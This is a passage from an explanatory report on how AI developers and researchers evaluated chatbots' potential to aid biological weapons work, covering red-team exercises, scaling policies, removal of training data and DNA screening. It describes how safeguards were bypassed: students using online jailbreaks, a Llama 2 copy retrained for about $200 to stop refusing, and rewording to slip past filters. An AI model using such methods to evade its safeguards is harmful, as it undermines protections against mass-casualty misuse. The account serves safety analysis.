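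Amodei based his warning about the next two to three years on what he called a straightforward extrapolation. He proposed roughly measuring an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these increase power roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over two to three years.

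That is a very wide range, and it describes what goes into training a model rather than how well the model answers biology questions. Amodei's fear that a system would fill in "all the missing pieces" depends on the assumption that general improvement would solve the difficult steps too. The assumption was reasonable given how models had improved until then, but Amodei published no biology scores that would have let others check it.

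Amodei's warning has held up well as a forecast about knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* shows that AI systems were mostly below human experts on public multiple-choice tests of this kind in early 2023, and have since clearly passed them on most. Anthropic later reported that, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Claude went from below the level of world-class experts to comfortably above it within a year. But the warning was about attackers, and a model that scores well on such tests would not necessarily help one.

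### Two remedies and a warning about open weights

Anthropic reported that it had added classifier filters to its public model and changed the model's training so that it could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology.

The change in training used constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had developed. The developer writes a set of principles, called the constitution. The model answers a question, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In TIME's example, a model first explains how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. When prompted to criticise this answer, it writes that the hacking would be illegal and unethical, and then replaces the answer with a refusal. The method replaces much of the human labelling that OpenAI relied on, but like other refusal training it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the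 model.

The classifiers were meant to make it harder to collect the many expert-level pieces that a harmful project needs. Even a filter that catches only one dangerous answer in five would let the answers to all ten steps through only about 11% of the time. This again assumes that the steps are independent, and a user who rewords each blocked request would do better. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had also built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules, which is a natural way to counter such repeated attempts.

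Anthropic said that the training changes "meaningfully reduce" harmful outputs, but gave no figures for either remedy. It also mentioned, but did not publish, a longer list of possible measures covering every step of development and deployment. The list may have included data filtering.

Both remedies depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Anthropic acknowledged this in its post, eight days after the release of Llama 2. It suspected that, without new kinds of mitigation, bad actors could adapt openly available models to extract harmful biological capabilities once someone released a sufficiently capable base model. The adapted models might be smaller or built for a single task. Amodei added that bad actors could build their own AI from scratch or steal a company's.

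This warning served Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company sold access to a closed model and Meta was giving a rival one away. But the warning was still right that refusals and filters are weak in open models.

### One sentence from Meta, a set of questions from Google

Meta's red team for *Llama 2* (2023) consisted of employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Over several months they attacked successive versions of the model, and Meta used the results to improve it. Meta tracked the average number of prompts per tester per hour that produced an answer that broke the rules. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The figure covers every kind of harm, and the testers judged only answers in English, though some of their prompts were in other languages.

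Meta wrote that it had specifically tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It did not say who ran the tests, how many questions they asked or what they would have counted as more than marginal.

The finding is still plausible, because Llama 2 knew less than its competitors. Google's *Gemini* (2023) lists scores on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. Llama 2 scored 68.0%, Claude 2 78.5% and GPT-4 86.4%, though the developers prompted the models somewhat differently. A model that knows less science in general probably knows less about weapons too.

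The word "mitigated" is harder to interpret, because Meta had done little to limit what Llama 2 learned. It left out some websites with a lot of personal information but chose not to filter the pretraining data for harmful content. It wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as recognising hate speech, and it worried that heavy filtering would remove some groups of people from the data, as the early blocklists had done. These are good reasons to keep offensive text, but they do not apply to technical papers about pathogens.

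Meta relied instead on safety training after pretraining, then published the parameters of both the chat model and the base model, which had not had that training. Within months, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) described an exercise in which the chat model almost always rejected openly malicious requests, while a retrained version nearly always tried to help. The main reassurance about Llama 2 was therefore that the findings had been marginal to begin with.

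Meta later studied the question more thoroughly in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which compared teams that planned fictitious attacks with and without the model and found no significant uplift.

Google tested Gemini 1.0 with a fixed set of questions: 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and more than 360 questions about chemicals. It concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm. These tests probably did not appear in the report's first version of December 2023. Google planned to add details before it made its largest model generally available, and the account of the tests mentions Gemini Advanced, which it launched in February 2024.

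A fixed set of questions has a great advantage over open-ended probing, because a developer can put the same questions to each new model and see what changes. Google did something like this in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which reported that prompts used on earlier models now often drew detailed and accurate responses. Google still expected its models to remain below its danger threshold in this area until at least the next regular round of testing. With a fixed list, though, a developer cannot follow up on a promising answer as an expert would in conversation.

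Google was also the only one of the three to mention filtering its training data for safety. It wrote that it removed harmful content from the Gemini data, but did not say there whether this included anything about weapons.

| Developer | What it tested | What it published | Remedy it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biology, through more than 150 hours with experts and a set of quantitative tests | A summary in words, without questions or scores | Constitutional AI and classifier filters |
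| Meta, in *Llama 2* | Help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons | A single sentence | Unspecified mitigation |
| Google, in *Gemini* | 50 questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and over 360 on chemicals | The number of questions and an overall conclusion | General filtering of training data for harmful content |

### From findings to thresholds

Tests like these are of limited use unless someone decides beforehand what result would stop a release. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House to internal and external security testing of their AI systems, with biosecurity and cybersecurity as the leading examples of risks to test for. At the hearing four days later, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thanked the president for acting but called the commitments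 "unspecific and unenforceable", as Hendrix recorded.

The criticism was fair, because a company could keep its promise to test, find something alarming and release the model anyway. Amodei himself wanted a law requiring developers to run such tests and meet set standards before deployment, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. Anthropic reported in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had contracted a third party to examine its model for misuse relevant to national security, and that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had tested its systems for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves.

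Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September, tied the results of testing to specific obligations. Anthropic borrowed the idea from the biosafety levels that govern laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) combines a description of what a model can do with the precautions it then requires:

- ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a system that only plays chess.
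- ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe.
- ASL-3 covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own.

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

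Anthropic classified Claude 2 as ASL-2 based on evidence from the biology project. It estimated that the model gave out information that adds little to what search engines provide, and sometimes information that is hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to raise the risk much. Anthropic had made the same judgement in the July post, but now, if a later model gave the hard-to-find information reliably enough to raise the risk substantially, that model would reach ASL-3 and Anthropic would have to meet stricter conditions or pause.

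The baseline for ASL-3 was the risk that already existed from sources such as search engines and textbooks. A model's level could therefore fall without any change to the model, if defences improved or the dangerous information became more widely available. But Anthropic would not lower a level on the grounds that other companies' language models already offered the same information, because each company could then use the others as an excuse.

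Anthropic also set a sensible rule for how thoroughly to test a model. A model counts as ASL-3 if it has the dangerous ability immediately or after further work, including fine-tuning, better prompts and connecting it to tools, that costs less than 1% of its total training cost. The rule addresses a weakness of the GPT-4 exercise, since OpenAI had left custom fine-tuning out of scope. It also means that refusal training alone can't keep a model below the threshold if someone could undo it within that budget.

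The precautions have little to do with what a model knows. For ASL-3, Anthropic listed stronger security against theft of the model's parameters, controls on internal use, automatic detection of misuse, fast responses to new jailbreaks and intensive expert red-teaming. It recognised that merely possessing a model could be dangerous if the model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, but it planned to guard the parameters and did not list removing the knowledge. The policy called for filtering data only if Anthropic let customers fine-tune its models automatically, in which case it would screen the customers' data for harmful material.

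OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including CBRN. A model was rated low if its information was about as useful as existing resources such as the internet or a textbook, and medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. It was rated high if it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. One criterion for critical was that the model helped anyone, even someone without training, create a known threat.

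OpenAI's levels thus depend on who benefits, a question its 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with search engines had left open. OpenAI planned to rate each model before and after adding safeguards, and to deploy only models rated medium or lower afterwards. A model that could guide an undergraduate towards a weapon could therefore be released if refusals and filters brought its final rating down to medium or lower. OpenAI could in principle have lowered the rating by removing knowledge from the model, but the framework did not require this.

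Both frameworks need good measurements, which hardly existed in 2023. Anthropic conceded that such evaluations are "fundamentally difficult" and that people still disagreed about the threat models. Words like "substantially" and "meaningfully" also leave a company testing its own product a lot of room for interpretation. Still, the thresholds had consequences. In 2025, within the two to three years Amodei had named, Anthropic deployed a model, Claude Opus 4, under the ASL-3 precautions for the first time.

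### Findings that outsiders could not check

Anthropic withheld nearly all the evidence for its biology findings. It called the details "highly sensitive", and Amodei told the senators he was describing the work at "a very coarse level of detail". When Matsakis asked about the experiments in November 2023, the company declined to say more.

Matsakis argued that there was not yet enough evidence that language models raise the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. Biosecurity specialists told her that the AI debate was neglecting the practical difficulties. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. Her research showed that each stage of a weapons project had required different, highly trained people, and she doubted that a model could replace what they had learned by working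 in a laboratory. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that virologists can't reliably predict the effects of new strains of even the intensely studied virus that causes COVID-19.

On the other side, Rocco Casagrande, who ran Gryphon Scientific, said that his team's findings about Claude and other models concerned him, and that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. His opinion deserves weight because he knew the field and had seen the models' answers. However, Anthropic had paid his firm for the work, and readers of the article could not compare his evidence with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. The two may not disagree, since a model can be surprisingly good at science and still be unable to teach someone to keep a fragile organism alive.

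Anthropic was asking legislators to act on an extrapolation from data that the public couldn't see. If the experts had been too easily impressed, or if the alarming answers had come from a few unrepresentative questions, no outside scientist could have found the mistake.

The developers replied that the details are themselves hazardous. The same argument supports keeping the GPT-4 questions secret, and it applies even more to a list of the steps that experts consider hardest. A similar concern arose after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when, as Matsakis recounts, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw publishing bomb recipes on the internet. Congress eventually did so in narrow circumstances, apparently to little effect. A company that never publishes its findings at least avoids having to withdraw them later.

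But as with GPT-4, the argument does not apply to summary figures. Google published the number of its questions, and this caused no apparent harm. General rates from Anthropic would have put rough numbers on the claim that the effects were small but growing.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Stanford researchers published in October 2023, compared the companies' openness more generally. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) reproduces its scores for ten developers. On disclosure about risks, Llama 2 and GPT-4 each scored 57% and Claude 2 scored 29%, against an average of 24%. On disclosure about training data, Llama 2 scored 40% and Claude 2 scored zero. The risk score covers every kind of risk, so Llama 2 could score well even though Meta wrote only one sentence on weapons. Claude 2's zero for training data matters more here, because outsiders who don't know what a model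 was trained on can't judge whether filtering would have removed the dangerous material.

Anthropic proposed a middle way between publishing its results and keeping them secret. It briefed government officials and other companies, offered to brief any senator privately, and called for impartial third parties that could test models and handle sensitive results. Amodei reported that the officials and private researchers it had briefed all found the results "disquieting". But people at a briefing hear a company's conclusions without being able to repeat its tests. Independent testers with access to the model would come much closer to verifying those conclusions.

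Anthropic took some steps in this direction in its later documents. The *Claude 3 Model Card* of March 2024 includes the catastrophic risk assessments that Anthropic had promised in its policy, so the results came out with the model rather than two weeks later. By April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) included rules for what Anthropic may redact from its public risk reports, how it selects external reviewers, and what access they get.

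## Two MIT exercises in 2023 and the proposal to remove papers from training data

Outside the AI companies, a group around Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also tested chatbots on biology in 2023. It published accounts of two exercises, in June and October, in more detail than Anthropic had given about Claude. After the June exercise, the group proposed leaving dangerous scientific papers out of training data. In October it turned to models with open weights.

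### One hour with the chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The groups could use GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models.

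Within the hour, the chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, outlined how laboratories obtain such viruses, and pointed the students to published protocols. They also advised them on getting equipment and materials, and on what someone without laboratory skills might do. Soice and colleagues thought an expert would have picked the same viruses and protocols.

They thought the chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through the whole process, mainly because of gaps in public knowledge. One of the four viruses would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists. The other three were unlikely to cause one even if released deliberately. On this view, the danger would grow as soon as scientists credibly identified a more suitable virus, even if the chatbots got no better.

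The chatbots answered most questions freely, with only an occasional warning against misuse. Two groups got past the few refusals with jailbreaks they found online, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that training from human feedback had "demonstrably failed" to keep harmful knowledge from the students.

That is a fair description of the exercise, but it covers very different chatbots. Only some had been trained to withhold such information, and the paper does not identify which chatbot gave each answer. GPT-4's refusals may have failed often, or the students may have got much of their help from models that rarely refused anything.

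The team acknowledged that this was "a qualitative classroom exercise", with no repeated prompts or detailed records, and based the paper on what each group reported at the end. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they knew better than most people what to ask. They could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so the chatbots may have contributed little to some of the findings.

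The exercise was small but influential. Science|Business reported that two US senators cited it when they asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether AI could help people create biological weapons.

### Under 1% of PubMed

Soice and colleagues wanted a safeguard that did not depend on a model's refusals. They reasoned that a model "cannot disclose or conceptually reason using information it lacks", so they proposed that specialists in biotechnology and information security identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death. Developers would remove these papers, and related material online, from their training data. Later models would then be far less able to supply recipes for making or enhancing pathogens, or ideas for new ones.

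A "preliminary assessment" suggested that removing under 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. Most of the removed papers would come from virology, and some from synthetic biology and bacteriology. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics*, PubMed held 34.7 million records in fiscal year 2022 and 36.6 million in fiscal year 2023, so 1% would be about 350,000 to 365,000 papers.

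This is a small part of biomedical science but a lot of papers to identify. A specialist who spent five minutes on each would need about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work, just to check a finished list. Compiling the list would also mean searching the other 36 million records, so developers would have to rely on classifiers.

Suppose that 360,000 of PubMed's 36 million papers are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Filtering would then remove 342,000 dangerous papers and about 713,000 harmless ones, nearly 3% of PubMed in total, and would miss 18,000 dangerous ones. Ngo and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with hateful web pages.

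Soice and colleagues did not explain how they reached their estimate. The estimate counts only papers, although the proposal extends to related material online, which might include textbooks, patents and forum posts. Because the team expected scientists to keep discovering more dangerous agents, someone would have to update the list for each new model.

The team conceded that models trained on the reduced data would be less able to contribute to research in the affected fields, but it considered such contributions "distant and theoretical" and the protection immediate. It also believed that no other use of the models would suffer. This seems too optimistic, because doctors and public health officials ask questions about viruses too, and some of the removed papers would probably help answer them. The judgement about research was reasonable for the chatbots of June 2023, but as models become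 more useful to virologists, removing the papers takes away more help with research.

Soice and colleagues thought the public would accept the proposal, since most people believe that pandemics can start in laboratories and do not want knowledge of how to cause one to spread. They argued that companies would have a strong financial motive to accept it, because a pandemic planned with their chatbot could expose them to ruinous claims for damages. Even open-source developers, they thought, would want to avoid the backlash and harsh regulation that would follow a single case of mass death. They also wanted outside specialists in biological risk to evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before the public got access.

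Removing papers from the training data would not stop a chatbot like Bing, or the GPT-4 that a chemist had connected to a literature search, from finding them online. A developer would also have to filter what the chatbot can look up.

Esvelt has since asked for more than the 2023 proposal to remove 1% of papers. According to Dance's New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Esvelt thinks AI companies should withhold much more biology from the general public and let only vetted people see it. Virologists who obtained approval could still use the withheld knowledge.

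### A copy of Llama 2 that did not refuse

Llama 2 was a natural subject for a study of open weights because Meta had published the model's weights after calling its own weapons findings marginal. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, by Anjali Gopal, Nathan Helm-Burger, Lennart Justen, Esvelt and others, compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with a copy tuned to stop refusing.

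Gopal and colleagues wanted to learn about future models with much better safeguards. They could not test such models directly, so they used the original Llama 2 as a substitute. The chatbots of 2023 often answered a dangerous question if the user sounded innocent, but they usually refused a user who announced an intention to kill people. Gopal and colleagues therefore told participants to make their pretended intentions as obvious as possible. Llama 2 would then respond to their requests roughly as a model with near-perfect refusals would respond to any dangerous request.

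The team recruited 17 people in the Boston area through professional networks. They ranged from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in virology. The team asked them to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a pandemic, and chose one that would probably fail to spread today because most people have some immunity to it. Participants questioned both versions of Llama 2 for one to three hours and could search the web for papers that the models suggested.

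To score the results, the team mapped several ways of obtaining the virus and listed the key information needed at each step. It then checked the participants' chat logs against this list, which it did not publish.

Eleven of the 17 followed the instructions closely. The original model almost always rejected their openly malicious requests, and after one refusal it often rejected later, less obviously malicious questions. The copy nearly always tried to help, though it often mentioned law or ethics first. All but one participant said the copy was much more helpful.

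No participant obtained everything needed for any of the routes, although one came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. The models also invented references and facts, which wasted considerable time for the participants.

The team then asked the copy for each piece of information that participants had missed, and it supplied all of them. Gopal and colleagues reported that the copy could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. This is weak evidence about novices, because the testers already knew which questions to ask and which answers were wrong, while the participants had to find this out.

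The team estimated that Meta had spent about $5 million on computing to train the model. Creating the copy that did not refuse cost about $200. Once a model's parameters are public, the developer's refusal training therefore protects only against people who can neither spend a few hundred dollars nor download a copy made by someone who has.

Gopal and colleagues recommended liability rather than knowledge removal. Anyone who published a powerful model's parameters, or failed to protect them from theft, would have to pay for a resulting catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever caused it. The team took the idea from nuclear power, where plant owners are liable for accidents regardless of fault. Developers would also have to carry insurance, priced according to the model's capabilities.

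Insurance could still encourage removal indirectly. Gopal and colleagues expected a lower premium for a model with no biological ability, so a developer who wanted to publish a model's parameters would have a reason to leave dangerous biology out. But a developer who gives models away might be unable to afford even a modest premium, so compulsory insurance could amount to a ban for such developers.

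### The missing control group

Neither exercise had a control group that used the internet without a chatbot, so neither could measure uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) calls such a comparison the "critical baseline" that the classroom exercise lacked.

The most detailed criticism was *Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023). The essay examines the evidence on biological weapons in a policy paper about the dangers of publishing the parameters of highly capable models. According to 1a3orn, much of that evidence traced back to the classroom exercise. 1a3orn argues that before restricting open models, policymakers should want evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops them from making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for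 instance, is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without censoring physics textbooks.

After a few Google searches, 1a3orn concluded that most of the alarming material from the classroom was very easy to find. These searches are no substitute for a control group either, since 1a3orn had read the paper and knew what to look for, but they show why one was necessary.

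Other specialists doubted that information was the main obstacle. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told Science|Business that the average person lacks laboratory know-how that takes years to acquire. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who develops AI tools for biology, was less worried about high school students than about scientists with doctorates who could use a chatbot to move into unfamiliar fields. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble a virus of the kind in their exercise. They suggested that chatbots might help people without such skills find other ways to obtain one.

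Gopal and colleagues responded to the objection that everything was already online. They argued that a chatbot simplifies difficult material, saves the user from reading many pages, and helps people judge quickly whether an idea would work, and they wrote that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." They did not claim that the models offered information unavailable elsewhere.

In reply, 1a3orn imagined a world in which nobody had invented web search until 2020. A worried biologist there could write the same paragraph about search engines, yet few people would want to ban them. This is a good reply to the argument as Gopal and colleagues stated it, because almost any teaching tool makes dangerous knowledge easier to use. The risk depends on how much easier a chatbot makes it. A chatbot that saves a determined person a weekend of reading makes little difference, but one that gets a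 novice past the point where they would have given up could make a large one. Later trials with control groups tried to measure the size of this effect.

One of the Llama 2 study's authors conceded in the online discussion of the essay that a control group would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The team had considered one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk for non-experts, but stood by the warning about more capable models.

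Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of the team at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also had mixed views of the study. Kaufman (2023), in *Public Weights?*, thought it did a good job of showing that anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model. He thought it did not settle whether current models already helped people acquire a pandemic virus, and wanted a follow-up with a control group. He guessed that people without a chatbot would do quite a bit worse, although a prediction market put the chance of this at only 17%.

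Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned such objections into a general test. They asked whether a study identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, provides evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself, and states its assumptions. Six of the seven studies they assessed, including the Llama 2 exercise, were incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't by itself establish that open models make society less safe.

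Gopal and colleagues had given the copy some extra training on published virology papers. Critics objected that the team was blaming the model for knowledge the team itself had added, an objection that bears directly on knowledge removal. In a revised version of 1 November 2023, the team wrote that the extra training had not appreciably improved the copy, but 1a3orn pointed out that the team published no comparison to support this.

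1a3orn went on to argue that, if the statement is true, developers could leave virology out of a model and safely publish the parameters, because nobody could easily put the knowledge back. That conclusion goes too far, because Llama 2 was not a model that lacked the knowledge. Meta had not filtered its data for harmful content, so Llama 2 had probably already learned from some of the same literature, and training on it again may have added little. To find out whether later training can restore missing knowledge, researchers would have to start with a model that had never learned it.

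The essay also accused the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had funded SecureBio and several organisations that cited its work, of paying for research that could only support restrictions on open models. The two papers don't show what the funder wanted. But 1a3orn was right about the design, because without a control group neither exercise could have produced evidence that chatbots were no more helpful than a search engine.

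### Chatbots and biological design tools

Removing papers from training data would affect large language models far more than other kinds of AI used in biology. Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes these models from "biological design tools" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Design tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents. In Sandbrink's view, language models mainly make existing knowledge available to more people, whereas design tools may let skilled people do things that nobody could do before.

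Sandbrink illustrates the effect of chatbots with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols, but could not get an important laboratory procedure to work. Sandbrink speculates that an AI assistant might have helped him find the fault. He acknowledges that the cult had other problems, and that it was unclear whether the chatbots of 2023 taught such subjects better than a search engine.

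Sandbrink's account of tacit knowledge is more precise than the usual claim that a chatbot can't replace experience. He divides it into three types:

- "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. A chatbot would hardly affect this barrier, though laboratory robots might eventually do so.
- "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that scientists rarely write down but could put into words. A good AI assistant could supply some of these.
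- "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields that no single person has mastered. A model that has learned from all of them could help here too.

Removing dangerous papers from the training data would work best at stopping a model from teaching facts and protocols, the kind of help the students in the MIT classroom received. It would do less to stop a model from passing on weak tacit knowledge, because much of the advice for fixing a failed experiment also applies to harmless biology, and a model could still learn it from the remaining 99% of papers. The effect on communal knowledge would fall between these two, since a model that lacked the virology would have less to combine.

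The proposal would have little effect on design tools because they learn from biological data rather than from articles. A developer could leave data on dangerous pathogens out of their training, but that would be a separate measure with different drawbacks, and the estimate of under 1% of PubMed does not apply to it. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) called on governments to evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures if necessary. They explained that a model able to design a harmless virus for gene therapy could also help someone design a more dangerous one.

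In 2023 most of this was speculation, as Sandbrink acknowledged. Design tools could make proteins with fairly simple functions, and he thought they might eventually design whole organisms. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues still judged that the tools' shortcomings limited the danger. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) reported that by August 2026 researchers had used an AI model to design viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Such viruses attack bacteria and could help treat infections, so the result does not show that anyone could design a human pathogen, but it is a large step beyond designing single proteins.

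Chatbots and design tools are also becoming harder to separate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to take their biological questions to AI agents, which will run several specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of these tools are open-source and lack safeguards, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which quotes him. Leaving virology papers out of an agent's training data might make it choose tools badly or misread their results, but would not disable the tools.

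### Checking orders for DNA

Soice and colleagues also proposed screening orders for custom DNA, a safeguard that works regardless of what information any model can provide. Scientists routinely order such DNA from specialised companies, and someone who wanted to build a virus would generally need it. Companies that screen orders check them for sequences from dangerous organisms and may also verify the customer's identity. Many companies already did this voluntarily in 2023.

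The team wanted all of them to do so, using a database that stayed up to date. It also wanted manufacturers to build screening into benchtop DNA synthesis machines, and contract laboratories that do genetic work to check what they receive. Esvelt had a stake in this idea through his affiliation with SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that works on screening, but support for it was much broader. Sandbrink considered mandatory screening particularly effective because every biological design has to become a physical object before it can hurt anyone.

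Screening has clear advantages over removing papers. It applies to people whether they learned biology from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course, and it can stop some of the products of design tools. It also doesn't make chatbots less useful to virologists. However, it only works against projects that need made-to-order DNA. Sandbrink also warned that screening would have to improve along with design tools, for example by predicting the structure of the protein that a sequence would produce.

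The US government took a first step on screening in its 2023 executive order on AI and has since made more progress. On 5 November 2026 it published a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. 王方 (Wang Fang, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"), reports that the requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days. Esvelt welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy saw the change from voluntary to verified screening as progress, but doubted that NIST, the agency in charge, would have enough money for the work.

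Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with existing legislative text. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

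Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told reporters that screening was necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more spending on vaccine research and on preparing hospitals for emergencies, which would help in any future pandemic, whether natural or deliberate.

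## From red-team findings to removal: the argument and the first benchmark

Soice and colleagues had concluded from their classroom exercise that developers should keep dangerous papers out of their models. In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues tried a version of that idea in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing such knowledge from models that had already learned it. The argument from the red-team findings to removal has several steps, some much better supported than others.

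### Five premises

The case for removal depends on all of these claims:

1. Lack of information is a real obstacle for people who want to build weapons of mass destruction.
2. Language models hold some of the missing information.
3. Refusal training hides this information but leaves it in the model.
4. A single failure of the refusals could be catastrophic.
5. The dangerous information is a small part of what a model knows, and a developer can separate it from the rest.

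If they are all true, a developer who removes the dangerous part loses little and gains a safeguard that no clever wording can defeat.

The 2023 reports strongly supported the claim that models hold hazardous information. Experts working with OpenAI and with Anthropic had drawn accurate technical answers from the models at least some of the time. Li and colleagues later found that GPT-4 correctly answered 82.2% of their biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%.

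There was also good evidence that refusals leave the information in the model. OpenAI had conceded that a model's capabilities "remain latent" after fine-tuning, and a cheaply retrained copy of Llama 2 had answered requests that the original refused. By early 2024, much other research had shown that people can get around refusals.

The 2023 reports were least conclusive about whether information is a real obstacle. OpenAI called information one ingredient among several, and Anthropic judged its model's effects to be small. Lauren Kahn, one of the GPT-4 testers, told Gaulkin that she did not expect GPT-4 alone to let individuals get around export controls or reach privileged knowledge.

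Li and colleagues gave three replies to the objection that equipment and materials are the bottleneck. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get. Some kinds of knowledge help people overcome the other obstacles. And knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if those obstacles remain. The third reply is arithmetically correct, since expected damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by its harm, but the product stays small if the other obstacles keep that chance close to zero. They also conceded that a low-skilled person could readily find much of the knowledge behind some of their biology questions online, which makes those questions a poor measure of what a chatbot adds. Controlled trials of whether chatbots help people came later.

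Soice and colleagues pointed out that COVID-19 had killed at least 20 million people, more than a large nuclear weapon would kill in a major city. They thought the potential harm from a failure was "arguably too high to take chances". The claim that one failure could be catastrophic did not come from testing any model. Anthropic later said it had focused first on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI recommended a precautionary principle under which developers should have assurance that a model above a safety-critical threshold is safe enough.

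These judgements about the stakes are reasonable, but they don't show that a single bad answer from a 2023 chatbot could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had noted that harm often requires many accurate pieces of information. A catastrophe would therefore take a long series of failures, or one failure at the only step an attacker cannot manage alone.

The claim that hazardous knowledge is small and separable also came from outside the companies. It rested mainly on the estimate by Soice and colleagues that removing under 1% of PubMed would be enough. Li and colleagues were the first to test the claim on a model.

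### A refusal that holds 99 times in 100

A simple calculation shows why a good refusal rate may not be good enough. Suppose that a model's refusals hold in 99% of attempts and that someone makes 100 independent attempts. The refusals all hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 37%. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To bring this down to 1%, the refusals would have to hold in 99.99% of attempts.

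The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Someone who sends the same request 100 times will mostly get the same refusal, so their chance may be far below 63%, but a person who adapts after each refusal may do better than the formula implies. Once someone posts a successful wording online, other people may need only one attempt.

The calculation also leaves out the developer's response. If the company bans users after five refused requests, each user has only about a 5% chance of succeeding before losing the account, although a determined person can open another one.

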